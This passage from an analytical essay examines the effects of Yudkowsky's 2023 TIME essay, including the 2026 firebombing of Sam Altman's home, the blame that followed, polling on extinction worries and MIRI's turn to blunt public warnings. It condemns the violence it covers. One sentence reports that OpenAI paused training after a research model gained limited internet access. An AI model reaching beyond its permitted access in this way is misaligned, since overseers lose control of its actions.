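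Research gives some reason to think that violent protest doesn't help a movement, but much weaker reason to think that it does harm. Another commenter, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 80 percent confident that violent ones don't work but only 40 percent confident that they backfire. In experiments that showed people news reports about protests, peaceful protest raised sympathy for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while violent protest had no clear effect. A critic replied that such studies don't account for intimidation, and that few academics would want to publish a paper showing that violence works.

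Most people who expect extinction also think murder is wrong, which is a simpler reason to stay peaceful. Yudkowsky gave this reason little space in 2026 because he wanted an argument that would persuade even people unmoved by morality. In a much older essay, he had argued that people should refuse to do terrible things for good ends, even when the calculation seems to favour it, because they deceive themselves so easily.

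A sincere believer can therefore consistently be peaceful, so Solana's argument about sincerity fails. His prediction that someone would get killed does not depend on that argument, because it requires only one reader who reasons badly or is seriously ill.

The day after the TIME essay came out, Yudkowsky countered in his first addendum that treating a call for a treaty as a call for violence "may even encourage actual terrorism". He did not explain how, but a frightened person who keeps hearing that Yudkowsky wants data centers bombed might conclude that his supporters would approve of a bombing. In 2026 he added that some accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, were taunting those who believed the warnings for not being violent. He said most accelerationists did not do this, and told young readers that opponents would never invite an attack they thought would hurt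 them.

The counter-charge is as speculative as Solana's charge, since both depend on guesses about how an unstable stranger will react to something he reads. Still, daring people to attack, even as a taunt, is worse than proposing a treaty, because the person making the dare at least pretends to want the attack.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The fire damaged a gate, and nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. FBI agent Alexis Villalobos states in the federal *Criminal Complaint* (2026) that Moreno-Gama had struck the building's glass doors with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside.

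Officers found a three-part document on him. According to Villalobos, the first part stated that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The second discussed "our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. The document also stated that since he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". Solana had treated violence as the proof of sincere belief, and this man apparently agreed, though nothing suggests that he had read Solana.

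More is known about what Moreno-Gama wrote than about what he read. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that he posted about death, destiny and the risk of extinction on Substack in early 2026. Over about two years he reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development. His username was "Butlerian Jihadist", after the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Posts on a Substack account in his name discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The FBI affidavit mentions neither the book nor the 2023 essay.

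The federal charges against him are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a term that legally includes incendiary devices. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) said prosecutors would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, and carry 19 years to life, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026).

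Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, told the Associated Press (2026) that he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, and blamed a mental health crisis for what he did. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* reports that she has accused prosecutors of "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder" case to please a billionaire. In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel and who they thought might be a co-conspirator (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). In July, Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*,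 2026).

Earlier, in November 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after an alleged threat from a person previously associated with Stop AI, another protest group. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence.

Other violence in April 2026 had no known link to fears of extinction. Less than two days after the Molotov attack, police arrested two people on suspicion of shooting at Altman's house. They reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama, and police released them while the investigation continued. Earlier that week, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of an Indianapolis city councilman who had just voted for an unpopular data center, according to *Why the AI backlash has turned violent*, an article in the newsletter Blood in the Machine.

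### Who blamed whom

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the Molotov attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". Garry Tan, who heads the startup investor Y Combinator, went further in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, calling the attack "the predictable endpoint of an ideology backed by billions" and describing Moreno-Gama as a member of PauseAI. The published evidence of membership seems to be Moreno-Gama's messages on a server that anyone could join.

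Accounts of this dispute often mention David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, alongside Lehane. But in the remark that The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI and did not mention the attack.

PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack" and all violence, intimidation and harassment. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had wished Yudkowsky would leave the airstrikes out of his 2023 essay, defended most of those who warn about AI. He wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that nearly all the leading voices among them had for years condemned any violence beyond what a state needs to enforce its laws. He conceded that it would become harder to convey how dire the situation was without encouraging threats or attacks.

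Yudkowsky replied in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that he wanted Altman to have no fear of "fire in the night" and to face only the force of the law, which people can predict and avoid by obeying it. He accepted that a movement's leaders must ask their followers to behave, but thought it unreasonable to expect every follower to listen, since some people in any population are mentally ill. He argued that demanding silence because a "madman" might react badly would give that person a veto over public debate.

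The companies' own leaders have also warned of extinction. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that in 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, all signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Altman has also compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project. If saying that AI might kill everyone makes a person responsible for the attack, Altman shares responsibility for an attack on his own home. Lehane would need a narrower accusation, perhaps that predicting near-certain death is more dangerous than warning of a risk, or that Yudkowsky identifies people who must be stopped while Altman does not. That is plausible, but it needs better evidence than what one man read.

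Online support for the attack further complicates the charge, because it suggests that anger at rich executives can make violence popular without any theory about superintelligence. Transformer found that people close to the AI field condemned the attack quickly, while many others on Reddit and Instagram joked about it or asked how to contribute to a bail fund. Similar crowds had treated Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in 2024, as a hero.

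### A peaceful outlet

Transformer also argues that political organising gives frightened people a better outlet for their anger than attempted murder. Climate activists have spent decades telling the public that its future is at stake, yet oil executives have not faced the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. If the AI safety community said nothing in public, it would leave frightened people to follow populists or decide on their own how to respond.

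On Yudkowsky's reasoning, a climate activist has more to gain from sabotage than an AI activist does, because every power plant that closes means a little less carbon dioxide. If even the climate movement has produced few attacks on people, alarming messages alone are unlikely to produce many. But most climate activists do not tell the public that everyone will soon be dead, and they can offer many partial successes.

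Moreno-Gama's case complicates the argument, because he had found an outlet. He had posted on PauseAI's server and, according to his lawyer, argued publicly for peaceful measures. However, he posted only 34 messages in about two years, and a chat server cannot replace a local group whose members meet, give each other work and notice when someone is unwell. The movement was also tiny, and the protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people.

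A peaceful outlet can calm people only if they think it might work. John Sherman, a former television producer who campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that the task was to persuade people "that they can make a difference". Yudkowsky's 2023 essay did little to persuade them of this. It described a policy that would save everyone's children, but two days later he told readers he did not expect anyone to adopt it. His 2026 essay does better, because it describes politicians who listened to him and ends with the hope of saving everyone, "Sam Altman too".

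### What a few cases can show about cause

The document that police found is good evidence of the reason its author gave for the attack, but not of what he would have done if nobody had warned him about AI. A person in a psychotic crisis may build his delusions out of whatever frightening ideas are around, and with different ideas he might have chosen another target or none. Even if the attacker was psychotic, the warnings may have determined whom he attacked and when.

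One attack is also weak evidence of how often such attacks will happen. If they occur at random at a steady rate, one in the three years after the essay is compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a true average as low as one every 120 years or as high as nearly two a year. The attack is equally weak evidence that the essay changed anything. Even if there were no such attacks in the three years before the essay, a single attack in the six-year period would have had a 50 percent chance of falling after the essay if the rate had stayed the same.

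Even a clear rise in violence would be hard to attribute to extinction warnings. Over the same years, AI became far more capable and more unpopular, and people lost jobs and fought over data centers. To isolate the warnings' effect, researchers would have to compare people who had absorbed them with similar people who had not. They would find very few attackers among many millions of readers and viewers. It is reasonable to think the warnings helped direct this attack at Altman, but there is no good evidence yet on whether they make violence more common overall.

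### Truth, foreseeability and wording

Causing harm is different from being to blame for it. Someone who shouts "fire" in a burning theatre may cause a fatal crush and still have done the right thing. If extinction is a real danger, people have a strong reason to talk about it even at some risk of violence. A warning that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million would, on average, save 8,000 of the people now alive. But this argument holds only if the warning is broadly right and helps, and a sincere writer can be wrong about both.

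Solana's prediction made the danger foreseeable by April 2023, if it was not already obvious. A foreseeable risk of violence does not by itself require people to stay silent, or nobody could campaign against abortion or climate change, but it does require care. A writer who tells millions of strangers that they and their children are about to die should expect a few of them to be desperate, and should tell them plainly that attacking people is wrong and would not help.

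Writers have the most control over wording. In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote about governments bombing a data center to enforce a worldwide ban, and he has complained that opponents shortened this to "bombing datacenters", which he never wrote. Sherman, who came to the subject through Yudkowsky's TIME essay, was much less careful. Transformer reports that he said on a podcast that the right response to the AI race was to go to the companies' labs and "burn them down". The Center for AI Safety, which had hired him a little over two weeks earlier to lead its public engagement, parted ways with him after clips of the remark circulated. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

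Sherman's remark deserves more blame than the airstrike sentence because it describes something ordinary listeners could do. Yudkowsky's essay has a smaller fault. He wrote at length about what governments should be willing to destroy, but he did not tell readers to leave force to governments. He said so on Twitter the next day, where many of TIME's readers would never have seen it. He later explained that the magazine had given him one day to write the piece.

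## Evidence on what the essay did to attention and credibility

Yudkowsky's essay reached the White House within a day. On 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary, whether the administration would regulate AI. He began with the pause letter, which he credited to "one thousand of the world's smartest people". She replied that the administration had published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights the previous October and that a "comprehensive process" was under way.

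Doocy then turned to the essay. According to the White House transcript, he cited an expert from MIRI who predicted that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who told him his delivery was "quite something". Doocy asked, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She repeated that there was a process and added that officials had seen the letter and understood its signatories' concerns.

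Some press accounts misdate this exchange, but Jean-Pierre said the letter had come out the day before, which fits 30 March.

The laughter is weaker evidence of ridicule than it looks, because Doocy had phrased his question as a deadpan joke. He also presented everyone's death as the certain result of not pausing, whereas Yudkowsky had called it the most likely result of building superhuman AI under current conditions. Doocy didn't name Yudkowsky or mention airstrikes. Jean-Pierre gave much the same answer before and after Doocy quoted the essay, so quoting it won no concession from her and didn't visibly make her take the letter less seriously.

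No one seems to have published a count of the articles about the essay. Vice and Pirate Wires covered it, and a line from it was heard on television during the briefing, but the letter was an easier story for reporters because it had famous names and a modest request. When YouGov polled Americans about a pause the following week, it described the letter but did not mention the essay.

TIME's 1.6 million print readers are about 0.6 percent of American adults. If the essay had turned every one of them from unworried to worried, the share of adults who were worried would have risen by 0.6 percentage points, far too little to detect in an ordinary poll. The essay reached many more people online, but its direct effect still would not show up in a poll unless it had persuaded several million of them.

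### Four friends

The only direct test of how outsiders reacted to the essay that week was one lilly ran on four friends. She chose people she considered smart and reasonable who had no ties to effective altruism and lived outside the San Francisco Bay Area. In jacquesthibs's thread, she described them as "definitely not representative TIME readers" but possibly similar to the people the movement wanted to reach.

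All four friends wanted more caution. One found the essay hard to argue with and thought it obvious that AI development should slow down. Another expected AI to make the world better, while admitting a possible bias towards optimism, but still wanted more safeguards because there were almost none. Two complained about the tone. lilly did not report anyone endorsing a worldwide ban or commenting on the airstrikes.

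This proves very little. Even if she had drawn the four at random, a result of four out of four would be compatible with a true share as low as 40 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. They were also her friends, and she had not asked their views before they read the essay, so some or all may already have wanted safeguards. She doubted that they were trying to please her, since she had discussed AI risk with only one of them. The test does count against the strongest form of jacquesthibs's fear, that the essay would simply alienate people, because at least two readers disliked how Yudkowsky wrote and still agreed that something should be done.

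### What the polls measured

Five days after the essay came out, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, a widely reported total of 46 percent.

Critics pointed out that the same poll had just asked about the pause letter and its fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened people. YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. It moved the pause question to the end, asked about eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. Ten percent did, but the total was again 46 percent.

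The result is therefore robust, but it means less than it seems to. In the second poll, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. AI came fifth of the nine threats, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. More people were concerned about extinction by AI than about extinction in general, which is inconsistent, since extinction by AI is a form of extinction. The question is also ambiguous, because a person may be "concerned" about something likely or about something unlikely but terrible.

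The bigger problem in judging the essay's effect is that YouGov started asking only after publication, so nobody knows whether the figure in February 2023 would have been 30 percent or 46 percent. The later polls do show what happened next.

| Date of YouGov poll | People polled | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
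| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Concern fell to 43 percent in YouGov's November 2023 poll and to 39 percent in a YouGov poll from 2024. MarketingProfs reports the low of 36 percent at the end of that year. The decline was roughly what Brian Tomasik had feared would follow a few years without a disaster. Concern then rose from 37 percent in March 2025 to 43 percent three months later (YouGov, 2025) and 45 percent the next spring (YouGov, 2026). With a margin of error of nearly four points, the 45 percent figure is indistinguishable from the one in the week after the essay.

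Total concern has stayed stable, but liberals have become more worried than conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 percent by the time of the article in 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar gap between the parties. In a poll of 18 to 21 September, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. The public is now partly divided along political lines over extinction, which it was not when Yudkowsky published his essay in 2023.

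Other pollsters have reported much higher figures, mostly because they asked about something weaker than extinction. In May 2023, Reuters and Ipsos found that 61 percent of 4,415 adults believed AI could threaten the future of civilization, according to Reason. Common Dreams covered a Politico poll published in September 2026 under the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). But The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes roughly the same share as seeing a "moderate risk", which someone can see without being afraid. The poll surveyed 2,064 adults, according to the Urdu-language Express News (2026).

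In the most recent poll to find a high level of concern, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. That is 28 points higher than YouGov's 45 percent from six months earlier, in the spring. Some of the increase may be real, since a good deal happened that summer, but we can't tell how much, because it is much easier to worry that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause the end".

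#### Worry without priority

People can also believe in the danger without making it a political priority. Lakshya Jain reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not choose AI as one of those issues.

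Those numbers imply that only about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. That is about 7 percent of the people who expected extinction, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else, which is hardly any difference given the rounding. Among voters, saying that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have almost no connection with treating AI as a priority, although Yudkowsky had hoped that policymakers would act once they realised their own children would die. Perhaps many of the voters who say this don't mean it the way he does, or don't believe that voting would help.

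Public support for restricting AI development has been broad but moderate. In April 2023, YouGov found that between 57 and 61 percent supported a six-month pause, whether the question cited the letter's fears, added its critics' objections or gave no arguments. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. When a Quinnipiac University poll offered adults four options, 47 percent chose slowing the development of powerful systems and 30 percent chose stopping it until someone could evaluate their safety. The second option is the closest any of these polls came to the essay's demand. It leaves out worldwide enforcement, but with 30 percent support it is no longer a fringe idea.

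### From the extinction statement to the training pauses

Experts' public statements shifted more than the polls did. On 30 May 2023, two months after the essay, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Unlike the pause letter, the statement mentioned extinction, but it called for no particular policy, so people who disagreed about what to do could sign it.

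In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The new demand had no time limit and was much closer to Yudkowsky's than the pause letter had been. Unlike his, it did not mention force or restrict existing AI, and it stated when the ban should end.

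The next big warning came from inside the industry, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that AI firms were "gambling with our lives". He had spent about three years in AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that his post passed 150 million views and several senior researchers publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried.

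Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" and thought the free market and cooperation between industry and government could reduce the harms. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who has often criticised the industry, saw serious risks from cyberattacks and disinformation but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone. In Congress, though, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Representative Lori Trahan pointed to a bipartisan bill to oversee advanced models. Three and a half years earlier, reporters had laughed at a similar prediction, though partly because of a joke.

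Coxon's warning differed from Yudkowsky's in ways that probably helped it. He reported what people at the companies believed as well as his own view, and some of them confirmed his account. He had also left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, which made it harder to accuse him of exaggerating to raise the company's value. Unlike Yudkowsky, he was not known for proposing airstrikes. The Next Web notes that the size of the response and the seniority of those who joined in were new that week, but the argument was not.

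The companies have since briefly stopped some work. OpenAI reported in *Managing Frontier AI Risk*, published in November 2026, that it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

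These pauses fall far short of the demands of 2023. OpenAI's lasted eleven days, and neither company's pause bound its competitors. Still, the pauses show some movement in the Overton window. In March 2023 the pause letter's list of signatories included no one from OpenAI. By July 2026 about 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter urging the US government to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. If the essay made AI company employees unwilling to sign warnings, as some of its critics had expected, the effect did not last.

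### Sequence and cause

All of this came after the essay, but other events around that time could also explain it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months before the essay, and millions of people had tried a chatbot. The pause letter came out on the same day as the essay, so comparing opinion before and after 29 March cannot separate their effects. In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks, and he had a scientific reputation that Yudkowsky lacked.

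AI also kept improving, and by 2026 it was causing alarming incidents. People who changed course often cited the technology as their reason. Paul Christiano, who had disputed Yudkowsky's certainty in 2022, wrote in September 2026 that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. OpenAI attributed its pause to what one of its models had done.

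The polls don't fit any single explanation well. If the essay or the letter had frightened the public, concern should have peaked in April 2023 and then faded, and it did fade for twenty months. But concern would also have faded if people were simply getting used to ChatGPT. Progress in AI explains the rise in concern after 2024 but not the earlier fall, because the models were improving then too. Neither novelty nor progress explains why liberals became so much more worried while conservatives did not.

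The essay's clearest effects were on individuals. Doocy quoted it at the White House, and it drew John Sherman into campaigning on AI risk. Greg Colbourn, who was already worried, wrote in jacquesthibs's thread that he "broke down to tears" after reading it, and compared the clip of the briefing to the disaster satire *Don't Look Up*. These cases show that the essay reached people and moved some of them, but they don't establish its net effect, because people who read it and stopped listening had less reason to say so in public.

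The Future of Life Institute's change of position is probably the best candidate for a larger influence of the essay. Yudkowsky had criticised the institute's letter for asking too little, and by 2025 it was asking for something close to what he wanted. But his book came out a month before the new statement, MIRI had spent more than two years making the same case to officials and the public, and Hinton and Bengio had been warning people throughout. If Yudkowsky did influence the institute, the essay was at most the start of that influence.

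### Do radicals help moderates?

Some of the essay's defenders hoped it would help even if everyone rejected its proposals. NickLaing wrote in the forum thread that, on the little evidence available, "extreme actions or talk" might draw attention to a cause and raise support for its more moderate groups. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's more extreme members change support for its moderates. The effect can be positive, if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if the public decides that the whole movement is extreme.

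In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. In each experiment, participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of a second group in the same movement that was either radical or moderate. People supported the moderate group more when the second group was radical, because the moderate group seemed less extreme by contrast and so they identified with it more.

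In the experiments, radical tactics such as destroying property or using violence produced the effect, but a radical agenda did not. NickLaing's phrase "actions or talk" omits this distinction. Yudkowsky had a radical agenda but used a very conventional tactic, an opinion piece in a news magazine. On the most direct reading, then, the experiments give no reason to think that his essay made the pause letter look more reasonable or that the essay did harm.

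Some readers took Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes as a call for violence, and they may have reacted to it as people do to violent tactics. But participants in the experiments judged activists who broke things themselves, and nobody knows whether proposing that governments bomb a data center has the same effect.

The benefit also goes to the moderates rather than the radicals. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff reported six experiments in which people supported a movement less when its members used extreme protest tactics, such as blocking highways or vandalism. In five of the six, support for the movement's central cause also fell. The two papers are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the audience sees one group or two. Readers who distinguished Yudkowsky from the Future of Life Institute might have warmed to the institute, while those who grouped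 them together as "AI doomers" might have turned against both.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much milder group. Again, the radicals had used radical tactics, and the moderates were a household name with decades of history. In March 2023 the AI safety movement had no equivalent of Friends of the Earth, and most Americans would have first encountered its moderates and its radical in the same week.

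### Tests of extinction messages

Experiments on extinction warnings are closer to the essay's content. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. They showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks increased concern about those risks without reducing concern about immediate harms such as bias, which worried participants much more to begin with.

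This result probably applies to the essay, at least in part. It suggests that readers who took in Yudkowsky's warning became more worried about extinction, and it counts against Margaret Mitchell's objection that such warnings distract from present harms. But a headline is far milder than an essay in which a mother grieves over her daughter's first lost tooth. Hoes and Gilardi also did not measure the effects people had argued about in 2023, namely whether people trusted the speaker and whether a demand for a ban enforced by airstrikes made them less willing to accept the warning.

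Engagious (2026), which tests political messages, looked at who should deliver the warning. In its first round of research, it told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. That might help explain why only liberals have grown more worried since 2023, but so might the politics of the intervening years. The result also doesn't show how people react to Yudkowsky, who doesn't run an AI company and has only a book to sell.

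The same research raises a problem for the argument that people making a large demand must give their real reason for it. Respondents supported six policies, including a compulsory "kill switch" and tighter export controls on AI chips, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Frightening people seems unnecessary for measures like these. The same may not be true of a worldwide ban, which would require much greater sacrifices, and people might well refuse it unless they thought their lives depended on it.

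Researchers could easily design a better experiment, randomly assigning people to read the whole essay, the essay without its two sentences on airstrikes and nuclear war, the pause letter, or an unrelated article. A month later they could ask how worried the participants were, which policies they supported and whom they trusted. About 1,600 people per group would give the researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between any two groups. The total of 6,400 is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. The experiment would finally show whether the two sentences reduced support for Yudkowsky among ordinary readers, but not how much support he lost among officials and AI researchers, who are too few to recruit by the thousand and mostly made up their minds about him long ago.

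## The 2025 case for blunt warnings and its use of the 2023 experience

MIRI had settled its strategy before most of this evidence existed. Malo Bourgon announced in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published in January 2024, that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. He listed the reception of Yudkowsky's TIME essay among his reasons, and this is the clearest link between the essay and MIRI's later campaign. Most people who argued for blunt warnings in 2025 did not mention the essay, so its connection to their arguments is only inferred.

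### From research to public communication

MIRI had long put more hope in a technical answer than in an international ban, because the obstacles to a ban were obvious. By 2023 it had less hope for alignment research, and its public outreach was going better than expected. Bourgon wrote that the institute had been "positively surprised" by the reaction to Yudkowsky's February 2023 interview on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, and to his essay, which was TIME's highest-traffic page for a week. The podcast's hosts were more willing to listen than Yudkowsky had expected, according to TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023).

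Traffic measures attention, but people also click on articles that appal them, and Bourgon gave no figures on how many readers agreed. His stronger evidence came from a Senate forum on AI that he attended later in 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). Bourgon also credited the one-sentence extinction statement and the public statements of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so the essay was one influence among several.

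He wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to impose one later. His colleague Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI was better at research than at campaigning, and expected more from persuading decision-makers at the labs than from regulation in the next one to three years. Nearly three years later, no government had imposed the moratorium MIRI wanted.

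One commenter on the update also objected, fearing that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment research seemed to make progress, even if the progress was illusory. Another, orthonormal, replied that MIRI should say what it believed anyway, and that people *should* trust it less on other subjects if it turned out to be wrong about alignment. This standard is fair, but it does little to reassure colleagues whose credibility might fall along with MIRI's.

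MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the new aim as an agreement between governments to hold back the most advanced AI "for a very long time". A month later MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy under the heading "Shut it Down", the words that end Yudkowsky's essay. MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it. Several people had advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic and save up credibility. She declined, partly because many other organisations were already doing that, and many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but said something weaker in public. She also thought audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that only the full message would motivate measures as drastic as the ones MIRI wanted. She accepted that some people might stop inviting MIRI to meetings.

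The strategy included a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out. MIRI would not organise protests, and it did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous. It hoped to find another spokesperson, partly because so much already depended on his time and energy.

Someone speaking for MIRI did admit one mistake in a forum discussion, saying the institute had not anticipated how people would receive the essay's wording about airstrikes and would probably have made the meaning clearer if it had. MIRI also concluded from the essay that the public would listen to a warning of extinction.

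### What the book claims

Nate Soares began talking to congressional staff in Washington in the summer of 2023. Their reaction was a large part of why he proposed the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to Yudkowsky. The two started work in early 2024 and published it in September 2025.

Their thesis is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They do not say when that might happen. They want every project aimed at superintelligence to stop, but they are hopeful about narrow AI for medicine, much as Yudkowsky had considered an exception for biology in 2023. Albergotti (2025) noted in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, an interview from the week before publication, that the projects they want stopped include Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after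 leaving OpenAI.

Yudkowsky told Albergotti that the book might put some people off. He thought that sooner or later somebody had to "say what's actually happening" and find out how people would react.

### Soares's argument for courage

Soares explained the reasoning behind this approach in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (June 2025). He used "courage" to mean saying plainly what one is really worried about. A speaker could do this politely, for instance by telling a senator that the two of them could work together on something else without agreeing about extinction. He considered it cowardly for someone who feared superintelligence to talk about terrorists making bioweapons instead, or to call the danger a small "tail risk" when they thought it was large.

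Soares first argued that listeners pick up on social cues. They will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat. He also thought advocates forgot how much authority they could call on. When someone was dismissive, he would ask what they knew that Nobel laureates, the heads of AI labs and the most cited researchers in the field did not.

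He then argued that pairing an extreme warning with a mild demand makes listeners suspect another motive, because someone who truly expected everyone to die would hardly settle for asking companies for an annual report. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, Soares adds that measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism would do little to stop a superintelligence, and that there may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the danger of superintelligence.

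He also believed that officials were more ready for the subject than advocates assumed. At a dinner in late 2024, he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest warning any of them gave was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that an AI able to improve itself would wipe out humanity, perhaps starting in as little as three years.

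Soares suspected that advocates mistook their own discomfort at saying something strange for evidence that others would react badly. Someone who never gives a blunt warning, or gives it while visibly embarrassed, learns little about how people would respond to it.

This is the most persuasive part of his case, because it explains how a whole field could misjudge its audience for years. The claim about mild demands is weaker. Suspicion about the pause letter's motives fits it, but Engagious found support for modest measures, which suggests that ordinary voters, at least, do not find modest requests suspicious.

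#### What other campaigners had noticed

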